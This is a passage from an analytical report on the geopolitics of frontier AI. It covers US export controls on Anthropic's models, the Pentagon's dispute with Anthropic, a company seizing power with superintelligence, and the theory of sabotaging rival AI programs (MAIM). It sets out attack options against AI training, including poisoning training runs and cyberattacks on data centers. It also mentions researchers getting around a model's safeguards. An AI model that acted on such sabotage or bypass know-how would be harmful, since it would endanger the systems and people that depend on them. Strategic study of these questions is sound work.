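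Davidson answered that the leading company would need help from existing firms such as ASML. ASML could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the next company to build superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could hack ASML, buy it, or hire away its employees and suppliers. Davidson doubts that hacking would work, since such firms keep their most valuable knowledge on offline machines and in people's heads, and he expects that going around ASML would delay the leader by many months. But he concedes that ASML would have no other company to wait for if the leader could stop anyone else from building superintelligence for years.

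Kokotajlo's plan requires a wide gap between the leader's second-best AI and the best that anyone else offers, and today's gap is too narrow. Epoch AI finds that since January the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones on average. *How far behind are open models?* estimates four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot prepare for as easily. A company that sold only models a year behind its best would compete with better models that customers could download for free.

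### The restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic held back a leading model, Mythos Preview, in April 2026 for safety reasons. The model was so good at finding software flaws that the company at first gave it only to roughly 50 partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, through a program called Project Glasswing. This was meant to let them repair their software before attackers had similar AI. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

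The White House objected when Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organizations access to Mythos, according to Security Boulevard's *White House Pushes Back Against Anthropic’s Mythos Expansion* (2026). One concern was security. Another, according to Newsquawk's *Anthropic looks to give more companies and organizations access*, which relays a report from the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, was that more users might leave the US government too little computing power to use Mythos effectively. A leader that is short of chips has to choose between serving foreign customers and running more AI for its own research or intelligence work.

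On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organizations, in more than 15 countries, early access to Mythos. It expected many other AI companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. Moonshot released one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October, less than five months later, so early access to Mythos was a valuable favor for only about half a year after the model's April launch.

### The June 2026 cutoff

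On June 9 Anthropic released its next model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny both to all foreign nationals, even those living in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the order also applied to its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions for everyone.

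The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls entirely. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity.

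The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. The control showed that Washington could cut the whole world off from an American model within hours. It is much weaker evidence of what Washington could gain by threatening to do so, because Anthropic made the concessions and there is no sign that Washington asked foreign governments for anything. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites an official who wanted the models locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defenses.

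European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supply chains for AI and critical minerals, while the controls were in force. There is no public evidence that they joined because of the cutoff. A European Commission spokesman said EU legislation was "not up for negotiation", according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

The cutoff was also poorly targeted, since American customers lost access to both models too. A government that wanted to threaten to cut off access would need a way to check who was using a model, including indirectly. For example, a company's sales software may send requests to Fable 5 without the company's employees knowing.

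Foreign customers lost less than the political reaction suggested. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes British member of parliament Al Carns's complaint that hospitals, companies and researchers had suddenly lost Fable 5. But Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so few of them could have built anything important on it. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Techzine reported that some organizations could still use Mythos Preview. An article in Respublica considers a worse case, in which European companies had spent months building critical systems on Fable 5 before Washington acted.

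### What a cutoff costs the customer

A seller that threatens to cut off a customer's access to its model can threaten much less than the full value of the service, because the customer can switch to another model. The customer loses only the difference in value between that model and the best one it can still get, plus the cost of switching. Suppose a hypothetical bank gets $100 million of value a year from the leader's model and could get $80 million from an alternative, after spending $10 million to switch. A one-year cutoff would cost it $30 million. If it already had the second model running and could switch for $1 million, the cutoff would cost it $21 million.

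Open-weight models weaken the threat of cutting off access because nobody can switch off a copy that a customer has downloaded. According to Epoch AI's figures, a customer that switches to an open-weight model loses about four months of progress.

Hardware gives the United States more leverage than models do. Nolan cites estimates that the EU relies on foreign countries for 70 percent of its cloud computing, and that the United States and China together control about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power. A European hospital that downloaded Kimi could still need an American company's data center to run it.

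Using several suppliers protects a customer if one company fails or raises its prices, but it offers less protection against intervention by the US government if all the suppliers are American. The European Commission could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber while it waited for Mythos, but OpenAI also had to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 in June because of the US government's concerns.

Chinese models carry a similar risk. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* advised companies that rely on them to keep a backup provider, because Chinese officials were discussing limits on foreign access. A Chinese state-linked account has since said that DeepSeek and MiniMax obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas. Beijing could refuse permission for later models, although its draft controls exempt technology that is already public.

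Building a model at home would solve the problem, but few countries can do it. The United States produced 59 notable models in 2025 and China 35, according to Respublica, while European laboratories produced only a handful. Shortly before the cutoff, the European Commission announced a package that aims to triple the EU's data center capacity in five to seven years. It calls for about €422 billion of technology investment over a decade, but the Commission has not settled where the money will come from. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* describes a split among European researchers. Some want massive joint investment in European AI, while others think Europe cannot compete and should secure access through contracts and trade policy.

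Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that unilateral control might give the United States more leverage in the short term but encourage allies to depend on it less later. Russia's experience with natural gas supports his view. Russia supplied about 45 percent of the EU's gas imports in 2021 and cut off most of its pipeline deliveries in 2022. Europe paid very high prices but kept arming Ukraine and bought gas elsewhere. By 2023 Russia's share had fallen to about 15 percent. Europe would probably take longer to replace American data centers than it took to replace Russian gas, so Washington could use this leverage for several years before it weakened.

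## When a private company holds the lead

The US government can order a company to stop selling its AI abroad, but the best American models belong to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To use the American lead in AI, the government has to reach an agreement with a company or compel it to help. By contrast, the US Army ran the project that built the first atomic bombs, so Truman did not need a company's permission to use them.

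### What each side lacks

A company such as Anthropic has no armed forces and no legal authority to use force. It also has no spies to report on rival armies, and all its data centers are on land that some government controls.

The government has all of these but lacks the models, the engineers who could build the next ones and most of the computing power. Segal compares the roughly $3.3 billion Washington invested in nondefense AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in 2024. The first figure leaves out military research, but the gap is still very large. He also points out that the companies understand their models better than regulators do, so officials may be unprepared for a breakthrough.

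Before the military can use a company's model, the company needs security clearances and the model has to run on secure computers. The two sides also have to agree on a contract and terms of use, and somebody has to train the users. A lawsuit made Anthropic's progress through these steps public, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes it in detail.

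| Step | Anthropic's experience |
|---|---|
| Security clearance | Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting |
| Secure computing | Highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work, June 2025 |
| Contract | Two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| Terms of use | Talks from fall 2025 to March 2026, without agreement |

Eighteen months is at least twice as long as the American lead over China. But once a company has its clearance, the Pentagon and its cloud providers only have to test each new version of its model. If a start-up without clearance suddenly took the lead, its rivals might catch up before its own government could use the model for secret work.

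### The dispute over Claude

Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the US government's classified networks, in June 2024. By January 2026 its terms allowed the Pentagon to use Claude for foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

In fall 2025 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, one on using Claude to control lethal weapons and one on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control such weapons, and that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law did not address.

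The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military carries out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth pointed out that Raytheon doesn't dictate how the military uses its missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Officials grew more suspicious after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) cites an official who said an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir, a software company that supplied Claude to the military, whether Claude was used in the raid. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, wrote that the episode raised the question of whether Anthropic would disable its software. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

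On February 24 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, an emergency production law, to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

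Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on them. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

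The military was using Claude in its operations in Iran at the time. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI chief expected to need more than a month just to begin the transition.

### Why the NSA kept using Mythos

Within weeks of the Mythos announcement in April, Axios reported that the NSA was using the model, although the agency is part of the Pentagon. Anthropic's engineers were soon training NSA staff and building custom applications for them, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). About six engineers were at the agency, according to *Financial Times* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of that newspaper's reporting. Nobody has confirmed whether the NSA has used Mythos in an attack.

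By August the NSA had permission to use Mythos on an "experimental" basis. The agency was using it to test the military's defenses and look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A former senior official told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that giving up the model would have been "unilateral disarmament".

The Air Force meanwhile tried to enforce the ban on its contractors. In July it ordered them to remove Anthropic's products from weapons software, threatening all their business with the Pentagon. About a month later it paused the order, telling them to "stand by" and warning that the guidance might change again depending on the courts. A Pentagon official called the pause temporary. Officials also claimed that close to 100 percent of the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other frontier models.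 These included Maven, which suggests targets for airstrikes.

### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On August 27, the district court in California threw out one designation and ruled against the government-wide ban. It found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing them. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

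The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. But Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems, and it cannot see what users type. The government later dropped this argument and instead warned that Anthropic might tamper with the next version. The appeals court accepted this concern, writing that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that openly enforcing a contract is not sabotage and warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

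The district court found no good reason to expect Anthropic to sabotage anything. Still, the appeals court was right that control over the next version of Claude matters, especially to a country that wants to stay ahead. The military could go on using an old copy for years, but Chinese models would probably match it within four to nine months, and only Anthropic can supply a newer version.

### Who depends on whom

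The Pentagon could drop Claude because it had other suppliers, and it signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. But switching took most of the time that a typical AI lead lasts. Users also have to learn what mistakes a new model makes. An expert quoted in Scientific American worried that they would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

Mythos was harder to replace, and the government made an exception for it. A company's bargaining power with its own government therefore depends mostly on its lead over the next American company, and much less on the American lead over China. Washington can choose among three equally advanced American companies that are all a year ahead of China, but it may have to accept the terms of a single company that is a year ahead of everyone else.

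Little of the government's power over Anthropic came from the Pentagon agreement itself. The agreement was worth at most $25 million a quarter on average, while Curry reports that the company expected $10.9 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic told the court that the full set of government actions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", because contractors and other customers would leave too. The district court found that Hegseth had no authority to make his strongest threat.

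### What the government can force a company to do

The government's simplest tool is to refuse to buy from a company, but then its own forces lose the company's model. The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 for the Korean War, lets the president require companies to put government orders first. The president could probably use it to make Anthropic supply a model it already sells. It is much less clear whether the act could be used to make the company retrain a model or drop a condition of use. No law can make engineers do their best work on the next model, and those who object can resign.

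Export controls can slow copying, but the June 2026 controls also cut off American customers and some of the engineers who developed the models.

A government could also review models before their release. In May Trump abandoned a draft order for a 90-day review after advisers, including David Sacks, argued that it would help Chinese competitors. Ninety days is about half of a six-month lead, but if the company could keep using the model for its own research during the review, it would mainly lose sales. Officials would also learn what the model could do before rivals could copy it. In August the administration told companies that it would check new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or the ability to break into classified systems. These checks exempt open models, including many Chinese ones, so any delay falls mostly on American companies.

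Nationalization would give the government the most control and could do the most damage. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. Congress could authorize the seizure of an AI company, but its researchers might leave. Unlike a steel mill, which is still useful after its managers leave, a model is out of date within months without the researchers. Foreign customers might also leave, and their revenue helps pay for computing power. A government that expected a decisive advantage within weeks might accept those losses, because it would need only the existing model and chips.

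### Chinese companies

China's leaders are less likely to face a public refusal like Amodei's. A Chinese chief executive could hardly reject the army's terms and then sue the defense ministry. Under its policy of military-civil fusion, the state steers useful civilian technology to the armed forces. Segal writes that companies' interests sometimes differ from the state's, but that the Communist Party is clearly in command. He counts the stability of this relationship as an advantage for China.

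Open-weight models make the army even less dependent on the companies. It can download a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, run it on its own computers and retrain it without the company's help or permission. It still needs enough chips, and officers who know how to use the model.

Party control also has drawbacks. Beijing's crackdown on technology companies, which began in late 2020, cut their market value by more than a trillion dollars and frightened investors. If officials took over a leading laboratory, the takeover could slow its research, much as nationalization could in the United States. China's advantage is therefore clearest in using existing models.

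### Could a company take power by itself?

A leading AI company could already put pressure on a small country. Segal suggests that such a company might cut off a weaker state's access to models or computing power in a dispute over taxes or content rules. He thinks a company with superintelligence could launch cyberattacks or develop new weapons to seize power.

Davidson describes a more peaceful route in his Forethought essay on outgrowing the world. A company would first become the only supplier of frontier AI, perhaps by automating its research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would then have to acquire more than half of the world's factories, machines and other physical capital before a competitor caught up.

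The world has about $400 trillion of productive capital, far too much for any company to buy. Davidson supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of it and then has nine months to expand. If its capital doubled every month, it would have $512 trillion (2⁹) by the end, more than everyone else had at the start. If its capital doubled once a year, his estimate for the period just after AGI, it would have only about $1.7 trillion. He later added that the company might by then have AI well beyond AGI, which would make faster doubling more plausible. He considers the scenario unlikely but "surprisingly plausible".

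A company can control what it sells more easily than a government can control a whole economy. But it would have to build its factories in some country, whose government could see them going up and would have strong security reasons to take them over. Davidson expects the company to lobby, fight antitrust cases and make the government depend on its services. The NSA's exemption for Mythos suggests that such dependence can protect a company even from a hostile administration, but the exemption covered only one product in one agency. A government that feared losing power altogether would probably give up a useful model.

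The British East India Company conquered a subcontinent. In the early nineteenth century it had about a quarter of a million soldiers, more than the British army had when the company began its largest conquests. But the Crown had given it the right to wage war, which no AI company has. Parliament began to tighten its control over the company in 1773, and the British government took over the company's territory and army in 1858, after a large rebellion in India.

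## Disabling or delaying a rival's AI program

A rival state may try to disable a country's best AI, whether a company or the government controls it. A leader might attack a follower's laboratories to turn a lead of months into one of years. The follower has the same motive to attack the leader, and perhaps a stronger one if it expects to be defenseless later. Political scientists call it preventive action when a state attacks or sabotages a rival because it expects the rival to be stronger later. Some Americans wanted to do this to the Soviet Union in the 1940s. The United States already restricts chip exports to slow Chinese AI, though this is much milder than sabotage.

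### What a delay is worth

An attack that sets the rival's AI back by d months adds d to the lead, L, in the formula for the leader's window, W = min(L + C′, D + R) − C. If the leader is six months ahead, both sides need 12 months to build a robot weapon, and no countermeasure exists, the window is six months. Sabotage that delays the rival by a year extends both the lead and the window to 18 months.

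The rival may retaliate and set the leader's AI back by e months, which changes the lead to L + d − e. If each country sets the other back a year, the lead is six months again. Damage to the leader's weapons factories would also cancel the gain, by raising C.

An attack also warns the rival, which may then start on a countermeasure sooner. Suppose the leader's capability is ready at month 12 and the rival would match it at month 18, giving the leader a six-month window. An attack at month 3 delays the rival's AI by a year, to month 30. But if the attack also makes the rival start an 18-month countermeasure at month 3 instead of month 12, the countermeasure is ready at month 21. The leader's window is then nine months, only three months longer than it would have been without the attack.

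A follower that is six months behind can overtake the leader by delaying it for seven, but even a six-month delay requires extensive damage. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which implies that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. A country that lost half its chips for a year would then do research at about 70 percent of its former speed and lose three and a half months of progress. To delay it by six months, the attacker would have to disable three quarters of its chips for the whole year. The victim could reduce the loss by moving its remaining chips from serving paying customers to research.

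### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known analysis of sabotaging a rival's AI program is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). It argues that a great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence before it succeeded, because the AI would endanger that power whether the rival kept control of it or lost it. If every state expects such sabotage, none should dare to make a bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

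Their ladder of responses has roughly five steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly spoil the training, so that the finished AI performs badly.
3. Open cyberattacks disable the data centers' cooling systems or nearby power plants.
4. Physical attacks destroy the data centers.
5. The conflict spreads to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) gives reasons to expect that sabotage would be fairly easy and that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers that are too large and hot to hide underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security. A state could also interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years.

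Commercial data centers are easier to break into than isolated military networks, but destroying a data center does not destroy copies of a finished model stored elsewhere. Developers also save their progress during training, so they can resume an interrupted run on other chips. Secret tampering might do more harm than an explosion. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* suggests that China could make the United States afraid to use its own AI for military work by planting malicious code in American training runs, or merely by claiming to have done so.

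The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still retaliate. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM depends on each side being ready to strike first, whereas nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by doing so. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on a more stable arrangement.

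### Stuxnet and Osirak

Hendrycks and colleagues liken covert sabotage of AI to Stuxnet. The worm changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while the operators' screens showed normal readings, and for a long time Iranian engineers did not know why the machines kept failing. Obama administration officials estimated that it set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years. Some analysts doubted this, because Iran soon replaced the broken centrifuges and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing. Ivanka Barzashka, who examined the inspection data in 2013, thought the worm might even have helped Iran on balance.

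If the officials were right, a similar delay in AI would be at least twice as long as the current American lead over China. But Stuxnet took years to prepare and targeted equipment that hardly changed. An AI laboratory replaces its models every few months and constantly rewrites its training software, so attackers would have to work much faster, which better AI might allow them to do.

Israel attacked Iraq's nuclear program more directly. On June 7, 1981, its jets destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the strike say it delayed an Iraqi bomb by up to ten years, since Iraq still had none when the Gulf War began in 1991.

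The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, reached almost the opposite conclusion. The reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it. Before the strike, Iraq had been drifting toward the option of building a bomb but had no organized program to do so. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein secretly started one based on enriching uranium. Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who later defected, said that the staff grew from 400 to 7,000, though his former colleagues dispute much of his testimony. By 1991 Iraq may have been only a few years from a bomb. Nobody knows how far it would have got if Israel had left the reactor alone, so the strike could have delayed an Iraqi bomb by several years or brought it closer.

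The United States could make the same mistake with China. According to CNAS, AGI is not yet China's guiding goal in AI, but an American attack on Chinese data centers might make it one, and Beijing would probably hide the new program better than the old one. The Iran and Iraq precedents offer little evidence about escalation, because neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### Would the threat of sabotage work?

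To deter a rival, a state has to make clear what would provoke an attack. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear strike is unmistakable, while AI improves in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM has a red line, which they call an intelligence recursion: a large fleet of AIs designing the next generation of AI entirely by themselves. They add that vague threats can also deter. If the rival misunderstands, the state can use a small act of sabotage to warn it that it has gone too far.

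It has become harder to tell when a program crosses that red line since they proposed it. Amodei says that AI is already speeding up the development of its successors, but people still direct much of the work. Their share could shrink gradually, leaving rivals no obvious moment to attack. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion might produce superintelligence in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months to years.

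A state also has to know when its rival has crossed the threshold for intervention. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold warns that a state counting chips and data centers can miss a better algorithm. American officials said they were surprised in January 2025 by DeepSeek's R1, a model that had needed much less computing power than its American competitors. Washington might also see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and mistake it for a race to superintelligence. Closer spying would help, but the target could not easily tell whether the spies wanted to monitor its AI or steal it.

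When the stakes are high enough, even weak evidence can seem to justify an attack. Suppose a government thinks that domination by its rival would be ten times as bad as the conflict an attack would start. If the attack were sure to work, it would make sense whenever the chance of domination was above 10 percent. If the attack had a 50 percent chance of working, the threshold would be 20 percent. These numbers are invented, but a government with poor intelligence could easily overestimate the danger by 10 or 20 percentage points.

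Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They recommend data center inspections and technology that verifies where chips are. This is a good answer if states would attack each other even without MAIM. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that states would, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless research. But they think this could change if one side's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. Until then, a policy of threatening sabotage might create the risk of attack that it is meant to manage.

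An attacker also needs targets it can destroy. Wildeford and Delaney expect a determined state to build underground or to spread its training over many sites. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that hardening everything would take enough time and money to slow the leader down. Their reply is convincing for the next few years, while training still depends on very large data centers, but less so if a government started dispersing early.

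Escalation is the most serious problem. In 2018 the first Trump administration said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney conclude that China might rather risk American domination than start such a war. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same kind of threat as proof that vague red lines work, since no rival has taken down the American power grid. But if the threat deters attacks on the grid, it probably also deters attacks on the data centers connected to it. The example therefore weakens their claim that China would sabotage American AI.

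Even a believable threat may fail to stop the leader. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) note that giving up an AI program leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the country might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the leader would still have to spend heavily on protection, and that ignoring repeated warnings would reveal its intentions.

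Delaney puts rough probabilities on the argument, with the United States as leader. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to disempower it, a 60 percent chance that Chinese attacks would then delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down to avoid a world war. The product is about 25 percent, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI by six months or more. By his definitions, however, the first two steps alone give a 42 percent chance of a delay that long. The 25 percent is the chance that the delay occurs and the United States then backs down.

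### Why both sides might choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root, 2026), uses game theory to model the race to AGI between the United States and China. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma that the two countries play once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Invented payoffs show why. Each number in the table is what one country gets, depending on its own choice and its rival's.

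| | Rival cooperates | Rival sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage | 4 | 1 |

Whatever the rival does, sabotage pays one point more. Both countries therefore choose it and get 1 each, although they could have had 3.

Root then adds "wonder weapons", repeated play and preemptive strikes, and finds that each makes the situation less stable. Repeated play can often sustain cooperation because players can punish anyone who cheats, but that works less well when a single victory might end the contest for good. The outlook improves when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, which could give them a reason to cooperate.

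Katzke and Futerman (2024) think those dangers make the race a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the table's payoff for sabotaging a cooperative rival falls to 2, because the winner might lose control of its own superintelligence. Cooperation is now the best reply to cooperation, and sabotage is still the best reply to sabotage. If q is the probability that the rival cooperates, the expected payoff is 3q for cooperating and 2q + (1 − q) for sabotage, so a country should cooperate when q is above one half. Inspections that raised its estimate of q from 40 to 60 percent would lead it to cooperate. They would not do so in the original game, where sabotage has the higher payoff whatever the rival does.

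Governments' beliefs about superintelligence could therefore matter as much as its actual capabilities. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots, in which participants advised the American president. They first learned that the Chinese Communist Party planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it considered AGI and asked for government support.

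Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. These results fit the two games, but this is only a correlation. People who already favored a hard line on China may have been more inclined to believe in a first-mover advantage.

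### Riding out a rival's lead

A country can also prepare to survive its rival's lead without attacking. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry harder to disrupt and get better at quickly countering new AI-enabled weapons. The idea comes from the Cold War, when each superpower became less afraid of a surprise attack once its forces could survive one.

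In the timing formula, resilience reduces d, so sabotage achieves less, while quicker countermeasures reduce R. For example, the robot weapon built in a converted American car plant gives a leader that is 24 months ahead an 18-month window. If the rival could build its countermeasure in six months instead of 18, the window would shrink to six months. That would remove most of the leader's advantage without the rival doing anything to a data center.

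Mazarr proposes a similar strategy, with formal promises not to attack the other side's AI, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling far behind. He would also hide, disperse and defend AI infrastructure, which conflicts with MAIM because MAIM depends on data centers remaining vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a drastic escalation, since a country preparing a bid for dominance would build the same defenses.

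Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, which would give each side time to respond to what the other had built. If a decisive weapon could appear within weeks, even a countermeasure that took six months to build would come too late, and a government that expected such a weapon would still be tempted to attack first.

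## Revealing or concealing a lead

A rival that knows about a leader's AI can copy it, sabotage it or prepare for it, so the leader has good reason to keep it secret. But rivals won't fear AI they don't know about, so a leader that wants concessions has to show at least part of what it has.

### Green and Long's theory

The political scientists Brendan Rittenhouse Green and Austin Long study what they call clandestine capabilities, which the Saltzman Institute of War and Peace Studies' *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) begins with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The machine deters nobody because the Soviets have not announced it yet.

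Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret military capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime competition can change this, because the political gain from revealing a capability may outweigh the military loss. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability that it could duplicate and that its rival might not be able to counter.

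A simple inequality shows how these conditions work together. Let v be the military value of the capability per month, T the number of months it would last in secret, and R the number of months the rival would need to counter it after learning of it. Let s be the share of its value that the leader could replace by other means, and G the political gain from disclosure. The leader should reveal the capability if

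G > (1 − s) × v × (T − R)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a secret capability gives the leader 10 units of value a month and would stay useful for 24 months if concealed, but that rivals could counter it 6 months after disclosure. If the leader has no substitute, it loses 180 units by disclosing. If it could replace 80 percent of the lost value, the loss falls to 36. If it has no substitute but rivals would need 20 months to counter the capability, the loss is 40. A political gain worth 50 units would therefore justify disclosure in the last two cases but not in the first. In practice, the political gain is the hardest of these quantities to estimate, since nobody knows in advance how a rival will react.

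Late in the Cold War, the United States revealed one military advantage and concealed another. In January 1986 the US Navy published a strategy that included hunting Soviet missile submarines early in a conventional war. The Soviet Union could not quickly replace its noisy submarines, so the Navy lost little by publishing the strategy. The United States kept quiet about Canopy Wing, a program to disrupt the Soviet high command's communications. Soviet engineers could have fixed the weaknesses the program relied on, and a spy gave them the chance to do so by telling East Germany about it.

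A state may also disclose a capability to make its rival waste money. In *Selective Disclosure*, Mahnken suggests that a rival with an incomplete picture of a new weapon may spend heavily on defenses against it. War on the Rocks counts the unveiling of the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as successes of this kind. The Air Force flew the F-117 in secret for five years after it became operational, then announced it in November 1988.

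Disclosure can also spread a technology, and *Correspondence* (Allison, Herzog and colleagues, 2020) debates this risk. It is probably greater for AI than for stealth aircraft, because a laboratory that learns a method works can sometimes skip months of failed experiments, whereas knowing that stealth works still leaves the problem of how to build the aircraft.

### Which AI instruments a leader can show

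| Instrument | What showing it costs | Can it stay hidden? |
|---|---|---|
| A particular software flaw | Nearly everything once the rival installs a fix | Yes, until someone else finds it |
| An AI that finds flaws | Little at first, since it can find more | For months, if only its developer uses it |
| A broken code | Most future messages, but not recorded ones | Possibly for years |
| A covert persuasion campaign | Most of its effect | Until somebody tests the chatbot |
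| A new drone or missile | Depends on how hard it is to counter | During design, but hardly in mass production |
| Factories, power plants, satellites | Little, since the rival can see them anyway | No |

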